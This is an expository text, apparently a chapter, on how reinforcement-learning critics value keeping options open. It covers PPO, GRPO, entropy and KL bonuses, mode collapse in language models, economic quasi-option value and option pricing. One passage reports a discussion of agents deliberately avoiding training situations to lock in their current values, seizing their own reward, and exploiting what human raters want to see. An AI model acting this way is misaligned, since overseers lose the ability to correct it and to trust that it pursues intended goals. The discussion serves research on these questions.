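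When the critic is inaccurate, λ also affects the average. Suppose the agent has just learned to take the right door every time, but the critic still has the old values. Every visit now belongs in the table's second row. With λ = 0, the update discourages entering the hall until the critic learns the new values, whereas with λ = 0.95 it encourages entering at once. A low λ therefore delays the credit for a newly learned skill. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99.

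The discount factor limits which options affect the learned value. The best settings for the walking robot were between 0.99 and 0.995, at 100 time steps per second. A reward one to two seconds away, depending on the setting, would count for about 37 percent of its size, so much later rewards would add little to the critic's value estimates.

Schulman and colleagues train the critic by regression on the discounted returns in each batch of episodes, all of which come from the current policy. They compute the advantages before refitting the critic, because a critic that already fit the batch perfectly would produce errors of zero and leave the actor nothing to learn from.

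Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017, usually computes its advantages with the same formula. It makes several passes over each batch and removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from where it was when the agent collected the data. This keeps the batch close to on-policy, so the critic approximates V^π for a recent version of the policy. The critic does not refer to the best available action, so its estimates approach V* only if the actor improves.

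### Language models with and without a critic

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that reward and no discounting, V^π is the probability that the current model will answer correctly from a given state. If a geometry problem has a short solution that the model finds one time in fifty, that solution adds at most 0.02 to the value of the prompt, even if it would be easy to follow.

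PPO typically estimates this probability with a value head, an extra output trained to predict the rewards that the model's own answers receive. Some developers use a separate network instead. Either kind of critic estimates the value of the model's own later behavior and stores that value in its weights. Developers can discard the critic after training because the finished model doesn't need it to generate text.

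Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for the R1 reasoning model in 2025, has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward rᵢ is compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, and each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 while each incorrect one gets −0.58. The mean is an on-policy baseline because the current model (or a very recent version) wrote all eight answers. It is a Monte Carlo estimate of V^π at the prompt, though no network has learned it.

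GRPO treats an answer with two unusual steps much as λ = 1 treats the lucky episode in the hall. If the answer succeeds, both steps become more likely. But the model first has to produce both steps in the same answer. When all the answers in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing about the task from that group. For a model that succeeds one time in a hundred, all the answers fail in about 92 percent of groups of eight.

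GRPO uses the group's mean reward only during an update and then discards it. The update adjusts the policy's weights to make actions more likely if they did better than the model's average at the time, and less likely if they did worse. We can't read V^π for a given text directly off these weights. The network may represent its chances of success internally, but GRPO doesn't train any output to predict them. The model can still act to keep an option open if doing so led to higher rewards in training.

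### Process rewards and the choice of prover

A single reward at the end says little about which step of a long solution helped. Process rewards score each step. One automatic way to produce them is to let a model complete the solution many times from a given point and count how often it succeeds, which estimates Q^π if the model is the one in training. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, let a different model, the prover, do the completing. Their reward for a step is the change in the prover's success rate from before the step to after it. In other words, it is the step's advantage under the prover's policy μ, and training combines it with the ordinary on-policy value:

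$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where α now sets the weight of the prover's score.

This can credit an option before the agent has learned to use it. Suppose a prover enters the hall half the time and always takes the right door there. Its value for the corridor is 0.7, so its advantage is +0.1 for entering the hall and −0.1 for the side room. The agent's own values are 0.53 for the hall and 0.6 for the side room. When α is above 0.35, the combined score is higher for the hall, even though the agent still takes the middle door nine times out of ten.

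Using the model as its own prover adds nothing, because the ordinary policy gradient already contains the model's own advantages. A nearly perfect prover often adds nothing either. Under optimal play, a step's advantage is minus the loss Δ(s, a), which is zero unless the step makes success less likely. If the model restates the question, a strong prover can still solve the problem, so the restatement gets the same score as a useful step. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate, the trained models only rephrased the question.

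In between are provers that make several attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and a checker can recognize a correct answer, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Take a step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.3:

| Attempts (K) | Success before the step | Success after the step | Credit for the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
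| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

As the number of attempts K grows, a solution that the model finds only occasionally counts almost as if the model always found it. The value moves from on-policy toward optimal, and the differences between steps first widen and then disappear. Setlur and colleagues ran tests on mathematics problems with Google's Gemma models. Four attempts worked better than two or thirty-two for guiding a search with the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters. Adding the prover's scores to reinforcement learning made the trained models more than 6 percent more accurate than rewarding final answers alone, and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. The models were small by 2026 standards, with at most 9 billion parameters in the reinforcement learning runs.

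The best prover in those runs was the original 2-billion-parameter model, even for training the larger one. The model in training overtook the prover within a few updates, but the scores continued to help. They came from a verifier, a separate network trained to predict the prover's progress and then kept fixed. The verifier estimates value under the prover's policy, which the trained model no longer follows, so it can keep crediting steps for options that the prover would have used but the trained model does not.

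## How exploration raises or lowers the value of options

An agent has to try its options to learn what they are worth, including the ones that look bad. On-policy estimates include the cost of those trials. Suppose an agent in the hall has learned that the right door pays best, but still picks a door at random 10% of the time. (Researchers call this rule ε-greedy, here with ε = 0.1.) A random pick earns 0.5 on average, so the hall is worth

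$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Adding a fourth door with zero reward lowers the average reward of a random pick to 0.375 and the hall's on-policy value to 0.7575, while V* stays at 0.8. If the fourth door instead had a reward of -10, the agent would open it on only one visit in forty, but the hall's value would fall to 0.51, less than the side room's. An agent that compared on-policy values would then stop entering the hall, because it might open the harmful door at random.

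### Cliff walking

A standard textbook experiment shows this effect in behavior. An agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are undiscounted. One agent learns with Sarsa and another with Q-learning, whose targets assume the best next action. Both agents are ε-greedy with ε = 0.1.

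Q-learning found the values of the shortest path, which runs 13 steps along the cliff edge. Sarsa learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. During training, the Sarsa agent earned about −25 per episode, compared with about −50 for the Q-learning agent, which sometimes fell off the cliff. One move in ten is random, and a random move beside the cliff goes over the edge one time in four, so each step there carries a 2.5% risk. Over the ten squares above the cliff, the chance of a fall is more than one in five.

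The edge path is an option with a high optimal value but a low value for an agent that sometimes moves at random. If ε shrank gradually to zero, both agents would end up on the shortest path. But if a developer trained an agent with Sarsa at a constant ε and then switched exploration off, the agent would keep taking a longer path to avoid mistakes it no longer makes. Its cached values for the squares along the edge would be too low for its new behavior, and it wouldn't visit those squares to correct the values.

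### The self-confirming trap

Without exploration, an agent can misjudge an option forever, because it stops collecting the data that would correct the mistake. Suppose the right door gives a reward of 1 on 80% of visits and nothing on the others, for an average of 0.8, and the agent already knows that the middle door always gives 0.5. The agent never explores. It starts with the right door and keeps opening it as long as its average reward there is at least 0.5. One agent in five gets nothing on the first try and switches to the middle door for good. Others switch after bad luck later, so that in total one agent in four gives up the better door.

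Overestimates of an option's value don't last as long as underestimates. An agent that overestimates an option tries it, gets less than it expected and lowers the estimate. The errors that remain are mostly underestimates, so a greedy agent's values tend to include too little option value, even compared with the true values of its own policy.

This problem differs from that of the earlier agent, which avoided the hall because it rarely took the right door once inside. That agent valued the hall accurately but lacked practice. But the two problems reinforce each other, since an agent that avoids an option gets neither practice with it nor information about it.

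The usual remedies make the agent try neglected options, and some do it by adding value to the critic:

| Remedy | How it works | Effect on the critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled exploration | The agent acts at random, less and less often | Adds nothing, and lowers on-policy values while the random actions last |
| Optimistic starting values | Every estimate starts higher than any likely return, so untried actions look best | Adds value, which trials wear away but untried options keep |
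| Novelty bonus | The agent gets extra reward for rare states or actions | Adds value if the critic's targets include the bonus, and fades as visits accumulate |

If the agent's estimate for every door starts at 1, it opens each door before settling on the right one. Until then, it overestimates the value of the hall. If the estimates are stored in a table, each door keeps its optimistic initial estimate until the agent tries it. In a network, the estimates share weights, so a lower reward than expected from one door can reduce the estimates for doors the agent hasn't opened yet.

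The value loss in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains the critic toward whatever return the developer supplies, so a novelty bonus included in that return becomes part of the learned value. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes exploration methods for language models that favor answers the model has rarely given. If the training method has no critic, such a bonus changes only what the policy learns to do.

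### Soft values and the bonus for number

Another approach gives the agent a permanent reward for varied behavior. The measure of variety is entropy:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

The entropy of an agent's policy is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and log n if it chooses evenly among n actions. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) train agents to maximize reward plus α times the entropy at each step. The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth.

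To see what this does to the value of a state, take the action values Q(a) as given and look for the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Define a candidate policy p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Q(b)/α) over all actions b. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z. If we substitute this for Q(a), the objective becomes

$$\alpha \log Z - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

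The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from p, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π = p. So p is the best policy, and the state's soft value is

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

As α goes to zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum. If n actions all have the value q, the sum is n·exp(q/α) and the soft value is q + α log n. At α = 0.1, three doors that each give a reward of 0.5 have a soft value of 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.610, which is more than the side room's 0.6. An agent that always picked the higher soft value would enter the hall and give up 0.1 of real reward for a choice among three equivalent doors. The soft-optimal agent also randomizes in the corridor, so it enters the hall about 52% of the time.

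Every extra option raises the soft optimal value, since it adds a positive term to the sum. Under V*, one door worth 0.8 beats any number of doors worth 0.5, but at α = 0.1 it takes only 21 of those doors to beat it. Copies count too. If a programmer lists the right door twice in the set of actions, the soft value of the original hall rises from 0.805 to 0.872, although the agent can't do anything new. A soft value therefore depends partly on how the designer has divided behavior into actions. (Haarnoja and colleagues built their method for continuous actions, such as the force applied to a robot's joint. The sum then becomes an integral, and the width of the range of good actions plays the part of n.)

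The formula assumes the soft-optimal policy. For any other policy, the soft value is the average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s), so the agent gets the bonus only for randomness in its own choices. An agent that always opens the middle of three doors, each worth 0.5, has zero entropy and a soft value of 0.5. The other two doors add nothing to this value until training makes the agent sometimes open them, which soft policy improvement does by moving the policy toward p.

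### Whether the bonus reaches the critic

In soft actor-critic, the critic's value estimates include an entropy bonus. The target for an action is its reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, which includes the entropy of the agent's policy there. Bootstrapping carries this bonus back to earlier states, so an agent can learn to head for a state several steps away because it will have many good actions there.

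Most versions of PPO also have an entropy term, but they use it differently. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, adds the policy's entropy at visited states to the training objective as a term separate from the critic's loss, so the critic still learns to predict reward alone. The entropy term makes the policy more random in the states it visits but doesn't train it to reach states where it could be random. The paper's Atari experiments used a coefficient of 0.01, and its main comparison on simulated robots used no entropy bonus.

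Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the entropy bonus used in PPO "naive" and the one included in the returns "proper", because the naive bonus leaves out an action's effect on later entropy. On Atari games, the proper bonus did as well as the naive one or possibly better, even with settings tuned for the naive one.

A KL penalty looks similar but treats the number of options differently. Developers of language models often penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. The same derivation now gives

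$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}, \qquad V_{\text{KL}} = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

The reference probabilities add up to 1, so if all actions are worth q, the value is q no matter how many actions there are. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression for a language model's whole answers.

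The table compares the measures in the hall, with both temperatures at 0.1 and a reference policy that picks every door equally often. The PPO column assumes training has reached the best policy for an entropy coefficient of 0.1.

| Doors in the hall | V* | Soft value | PPO critic | KL-regularized value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One paying 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three paying 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
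| A thousand paying 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.191 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.805 | 0.784 | 0.695 |
| The same, with the 0.8 door listed twice | 0.8 | 0.872 | 0.792 | 0.733 |

The KL-regularized value lies between the reference policy's average and the value of the best available action. If the reference is the agent that opens the middle door 90% of the time and the right door 10%, its own value for the hall is 0.53 and the KL-regularized value is 0.607. If the reference opened the right door only 1% of the time, the KL-regularized value would be 0.517, and a door it never opened would add nothing. The KL-regularized value weights each option by how likely the reference is to take it, with extra weight for options with high returns.

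*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that with a uniform reference policy, the KL-regularized objective matches soft actor-critic's up to an additive constant. With n actions, the constant is α log n per step, which is the entire bonus for the number of actions available. The constant is harmless if every state has the same number of actions and every episode has the same length. In Schulman, Chen and Abbeel's Atari experiments with soft Q-learning, it made a big difference, because adding a positive amount at every step encourages longer episodes. A soft critic can therefore assign a higher value to continuing an episode solely because of the entropy bonus.

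A language model's critic learns to predict the KL penalty along with the reward if developers subtract the penalty from the reward, as in many PPO systems. If they add the penalty to the policy's loss instead, the critic predicts only the reward. GRPO doesn't use a critic.

### Entropy loss in language models

Developers train many reasoning models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. Entropy usually falls fast during this training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven models from four families, all trained without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The results fit the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy, so performance reaches its maximum, b − a, when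 entropy reaches zero.

Entropy falls when a model's more probable actions also have higher advantages. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer interfaces, cites the finding that this held throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two related methods. Successful low-probability answers raise entropy, but a model rarely samples them.

Even equally good answers don't get equal reinforcement. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the mean reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The average update to each answer's score is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.18 for the common answer and 0.06 for the rare one. As a result, the model samples the rare answer less often relative to the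 common one.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the reward does not favor this outcome. Once a model gives only correct answers, any split between them scores the same, so the final split depends on the course of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximizing expected return, and describes KL regularization as only opposing the pressure toward it. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because following the gradient of expected return amplifies whichever correct answer is already more likely, even though every split between the two has the same expected return. At the exact KL-regularized optimum, the two answers would keep their original ratio of three to one.

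Clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO put on each update, adds to the problem. With the usual limit of 20%, training stops raising a word's probability once it has gone from 1% to 1.2%, while a word at 50% can rise to 60%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) raised the upper limit to 28% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and entropy rose instead of collapsing. More updates per batch made entropy rise or fall faster, and less diverse training data worsened the loss of entropy.

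Improving accuracy doesn't always require losing entropy. Jin and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus that switches on whenever entropy falls below its level before training. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving and ended higher than without the bonus. The bonus's coefficient has to adapt, because a large one makes entropy rise sharply and a small one has no effect.

A fall in entropy is not always a failure, because a model that has found the right option should stop trying the others. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which deliberately minimizing entropy improved performance. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, counts a lasting fall as collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving. Its remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training with a stronger entropy bonus.

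### Which options the trained model still tries

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point at which the alternatives disappear. Their task was Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target by combining three or four given numbers. A program can list every solution, so they could count the ones that the model no longer found. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and sampled 320 answers to each problem:

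| Measure | Step 50 | Step 275 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single answer is correct | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| At least one of 256 answers is correct | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all valid solutions found | 33.7% | 11.1% |

The late model seldom started certain solutions on its own and completed them 1.8% of the time. When it was given only the first number and operation, it completed them 21.2% of the time. The model from step 50 completed them 11.3% of the time with the same help, so the model had become better at carrying out these solutions while it almost stopped starting them.

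This is the difference between Q^π and V^π in a trained language model. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the action value of these openings averaged at least 0.212, but they added almost nothing to the value of the prompt. Avoiding them wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the model's usual approach succeeded 28.5% of the time. But if something blocked that approach, we could infer little from the model's on-policy value about how well it could do with another.

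Larger models also settle on few solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on problems with up to 355 known solutions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol colored graphs, all 1,024 of its answers were correct, but eight answers to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. These tests can't show which part of a commercial model's training was responsible. The researchers also trained smaller models themselves, and in the largest of these, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

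A rare solution soon drops out of the data because few groups of answers contain it. As its probability approaches zero, so does the expected update in its favor, which keeps the probability low even if the solution has always earned a high reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this by saving one example of each correct solution and training on all of them equally often, no matter how rarely the model still produces them. This improved both accuracy and diversity at all three model sizes they tried.

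### Is incomplete exploration a defect or a protection?

All these remedies treat an untried option as a loss, but Byrnes argued in an online discussion of whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking agents that leaving options untried can also protect an agent's goals. Perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on one's head and taking cocaine until addicted, and a person with foresight does neither. Similarly, suppose an agent has come to value completing tasks because task completion and reward went together early in training. If it foresees that some situation would give high reward for something else and so change what it values, it may deliberately avoid that situation. Its critic then never learns the option's high value.

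The commenter Byrnes was answering objected that this works only if reward matches task completion perfectly in practice, an extremely strong condition. Another participant found Byrnes's story plausible if reward and task completion differ only in extreme cases, such as an AI seizing control of its own reward, but much less plausible if they differ slightly all the time, as when an AI can usually earn a little more by working out what a human rater wants to see. An agent can avoid a rare situation, but small differences occur in ordinary episodes, so training reinforces exploiting them without any special exploration. Byrnes replied that other influences, such as regularization, could still favor the policy with slightly less reward.

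The objection holds for small, frequent differences. When differences are rare, avoidance protects whatever the agent already values, whether or not its designers wanted that. Byrnes himself was very unhappy that agents might lock in their values before those values match what the programmers intended.

The protection also holds only if nothing else starts the option for the agent. Zhou and Li's model rarely began certain solutions, but it completed many of them when given a few symbols in the prompt. Similarly, a low on-policy value for a harmful option shows that the agent seldom reaches it by itself, but a user or another program could still supply the first step.

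## How uncertainty makes on-policy values credit options

In most versions of the hall so far, the same door was best on every visit, so an agent that had learned to use it had no reason to open the others. If the best door changes from visit to visit, a good policy opens different doors at different times. The agent's returns then include rewards from each door, and an ordinary on-policy critic can learn that having several options is useful.

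### Choosing before and after learning

Economists worked out the basic effect for decisions about land. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or decide next year, and clearing is irreversible. From next year on, the farmland would be worth 120, and the forest will be worth either 300 or 40, with equal probability, depending on whether researchers find a valuable plant in it. If the government had to settle next year's use today, it would keep the forest, which is worth 170 on average. If it learns the forest's value first, it can keep the forest if it is worth 300 and clear it if it is worth 40, for an average of (300 + 120)/2 = 210, which is 40 more than if it decided today.

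Write X_a for the uncertain payoff of option a. The amount added is the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$$

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea for irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher called the amount quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older "option value" that depends on risk aversion and can be negative. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) derives the formula above and shows that the amount is never negative, even for a risk-neutral decision maker. This is because the best option in each case is worth at least as much as any option chosen in advance, so its average value is at least as high.

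The difference is zero if one option is best in every case. It is also zero if the information arrives after the choice, or never, because the decision maker must then choose using only the averages. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, likewise explains that waiting gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty.

In the forest example, clearing now might bring in extra income this year. A government that ignored what it would learn would clear the forest for any extra income above 170 − 120 = 50, while one that took learning into account would clear it only for more than 210 − 120 = 90. When the government can clear any fraction of the land, learning does not always favor holding back. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it still does if information is worth more to a decision maker with more flexibility.

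Quasi-option value fits the definition of option value as the fall in a state's value when an option is removed. If we remove every option except the best advance choice, which is the one with the highest average value, the optimal value falls from the expected maximum to the maximum expectation. Quasi-option value is the size of this fall, so it is the combined option value, under V*, of the options we removed.

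### The hall with changing payments

Now suppose each of the three doors pays a new random amount on every visit, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a screen in the hall displays all three amounts. An optimal agent reads the screen and opens the door with the highest amount, which averages 0.75. An agent that ignores the screen averages 0.5, whether it always opens the middle door or picks at random.

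Suppose an agent follows the screen with probability q and otherwise picks at random. If the screen shows 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the agent expects 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q). Averaged over all possible screens, the on-policy value of the hall is

$$0.75q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.25q$$

A critic averages the results of the policy's choices, so it would learn this value for entering the hall, before the agent has seen the screen. The value exceeds the side room's 0.6 only when q is above 0.4.

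The number of doors now matters to the on-policy value, which it didn't when the payments were fixed and the agent had a habit:

| Doors in the hall | V* | V^π with q = 0.5 | V^π with q = 0 | q needed to beat the side room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none is enough |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.705 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

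If one of three doors closes, the on-policy value falls by q/12. The drop is 0.083 for an agent that always follows the screen, which matches the drop under V*, and zero for an agent that ignores it. Each open door therefore adds to the on-policy critic's value in proportion to how reliably the agent uses the information about that door.

An agent with q below 0.4 can still fall into the earlier trap of avoiding the hall and so getting little practice there. But each time it does visit, it can learn the general rule of opening whichever door has the highest number. In the fixed hall, the agent could learn about the right door's payment only by visiting that door.

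In the corridor, the screen is worth only 0.15 even to an optimal agent, rather than 0.25, because without the screen that agent would take the side room's 0.6. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two similar amounts. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve the forest (0.25 for the agent in the hall). The option value used in investment theory is the net value of preserving it (0.15 for the agent in the corridor). Fisher calls the two formally equivalent, but his proof relies on a cancellation that holds only if waiting would be the better choice even without learning, which it wouldn't be in the corridor.

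### A precedent from finance

Traders have long had to put a price on flexibility that someone will use imperfectly. An American put option is a contract that lets its holder sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, at any time up to an expiry date. Holding the contract is a decision process with two actions, exercising now or waiting. The contract's value is the highest expected discounted payoff that any exercise rule could obtain, so it is a V*. (Pricing uses adjusted probabilities for the share's movements, which doesn't affect the argument.)

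Any exercise rule is a policy, so its expected payoff is a V^π and a lower bound on the contract's value. Better rules give tighter bounds. Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, find a good rule by regression. They simulate many price paths and work backward from expiry, using least squares at each date to estimate what the holder would get by waiting.

Their introductory example has eight paths. The share starts at 1.00, the strike is 1.10, and the holder can exercise at the end of year 1, 2 or 3. The interest rate is 6 percent, so a payoff one year away counts for 0.942 of its size. *Pricing American Options by LSMC Method*, a published replication, reproduces every step:

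| Path | Price in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | When the learned rule exercises | Payoff | Payoff if held to year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.34 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.54 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.03 | Year 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Year 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.56 | 1.52 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | Year 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
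| 7 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.01 | Year 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.34 | Year 1 | 0.22 | 0 |

In year 3 the holder exercises whenever the price is below 1.10. In year 2 there is a choice to make on the five paths where exercising would pay something (1, 3, 4, 6 and 7). The method takes the year-3 payoffs on these paths, discounts them by a year, and fits them to the year-2 price x. The fitted value of waiting is

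$$-1.070 + 2.983x - 1.814x^2$$

On path 4, x is 0.97, so waiting is worth an estimated 0.118. Exercising pays 0.13, so the rule is to exercise. On path 1, waiting is worth an estimated 0.037 and exercising would pay 0.02, so the rule is to wait. The same comparison leads to waiting on path 3 and exercising on paths 6 and 7.

The same procedure for year 1 gives a second curve, 2.038 − 3.335x + 1.356x². The rule now exercises on paths 4, 6, 7 and 8, which replaces the year-2 exercises on three of them. On path 7 it exercises for 0.18 because the curve gives a value of 0.117 for waiting. Waiting one more year would have paid 0.26, but the rule's only input is the current price, so its decision can't depend on which path follows.

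Under the learned rule, the payoffs discounted to the start average 0.1144 over the eight paths. A holder who always waited until year 3 would average 0.0564. The difference, 0.058, is the on-policy option value of early exercise. A holder who could see each path in advance would average 0.124.

Longstaff and Schwartz's method uses the regression only to decide whether to exercise. When it fits the year-1 curve, it uses the cash flows that its year-2 rule actually produced, as a Monte Carlo critic would. On path 1 that cash flow is zero, even though the year-2 curve predicted 0.037. Stentoft's *Value function approximation or stopping time approximation* compares this method with an earlier one by Carriere, which approximates the value function itself. In Longstaff and Schwartz's method, a bad estimate matters only where it changes a decision.

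The lower bound holds only if the rule is valued on paths that weren't used to fit it. The eight-path example uses the same paths for both, so its rule is partly tuned to chance variation in those paths. *Leave-one-out least squares Monte Carlo algorithm* (2018) shows that this look-ahead bias can make the method overvalue options, and that with many paths the bias is proportional to the number of fitted terms divided by the number of paths. The example fits three coefficients to five paths. To get a real lower bound, we would freeze the rule and value it on new paths, and even that result would have some sampling error. The same is true of a critic that has seen only a few episodes from each state.

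In the replication's larger simulations, more uncertainty made the contract more valuable. For a one-year put with the share price and strike both at 40, increasing the share's volatility from 20 to 40 percent raised the put's estimated value from 2.31 to 5.31. The value rises because the holder gains from large falls in the share price and can ignore large rises.

### Goals that become known late

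The screen in the hall could just as well show what the agent should do. Suppose the three doors lead to a hammer, a saw and a drill. In each episode, the screen requests one of them, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for fetching it and nothing otherwise. In the corridor the agent doesn't yet know the request. Every episode looks the same there, so the critic has a single estimate to fit to all of them, and that estimate converges to the average over goals g:

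$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\, V^\pi(s,g)$$

This is an average of on-policy values, one for each goal. (Turner and colleagues' measure of power also averages over goals, but it assumes an optimal policy for each one.) Suppose half the requests are for the hammer, and the agent is still bad at fetching the drill. If closing a door means that requests for that tool go unmet, the option values are:

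| Tool | Share of requests | Success when requested | Option value under V^π | Option value under V* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Saw | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Drill | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The hall is worth 0.82 to this agent and 1 to an optimal one. An agent that compared accurate on-policy values would give up as much as 0.10 in reward to keep the drill's door open, even though it opens that door in only a small share of episodes. Its training never computes V*. For this comparison, the critic also needs some training data from halls with a closed door. Without it, the critic can only extrapolate their value from similar states.

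Current training methods for language-model agents often have this structure. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy to maximize the sum of its expected returns over many tasks, with or without a label identifying the current task. Without a label or other clue to the task, a critic predicting those returns would learn their average over tasks.

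The clearest experiments on preparing for unknown tasks come from robot planning. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that gets its tasks one at a time. If the task is to clear the dining table, the quickest solution is to move a plate to the desk, but that gets in the way of later tasks. Putting the plate in the sink takes longer and makes it easier to clean the plate afterwards. The robot chooses the final arrangement that minimizes the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of the next one:

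$$\text{cost of reaching } s' + \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\, V^*_{\tau'}(s')$$

where τ′ is a possible next task and V* here is the lowest cost of completing it. Computing the sum during operation would be too slow, so they trained a neural network to predict it from the arrangement of objects. The training data came from 250 simulated block worlds, each with 20 to 25 possible tasks. Planning with the network reduced total cost by 5 percent compared with solving each task in isolation. When the robot could rearrange the world before getting any task, the cost fell by 11 percent.

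The network was trained on costs from an optimal planner, not returns from the robot's own behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that an on-policy critic would learn the same values. But the robot uses the same planner for its tasks, so its own costs should be close to the training labels. A less capable robot trained on its own costs would learn an average that gave less credit to arrangements it couldn't exploit.

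The value given to an open option also depends on whose future tasks the average includes. In *Courteous Anticipation* (Stein, 2026), robots share a home or a restaurant, with a separate learned estimate of future cost for each robot. In the three-robot restaurant, planning for everyone's future tasks reduced total cost by 20.5 percent compared with planning for the current task alone, and by 6.7 percent compared with robots that anticipated only their own future tasks. In the two-robot home, the reductions were 10.4 and 4.5 percent. Robots that anticipated only their own tasks also kept options open, but they had no reason to preserve options that only another robot would need.

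### What the average leaves out

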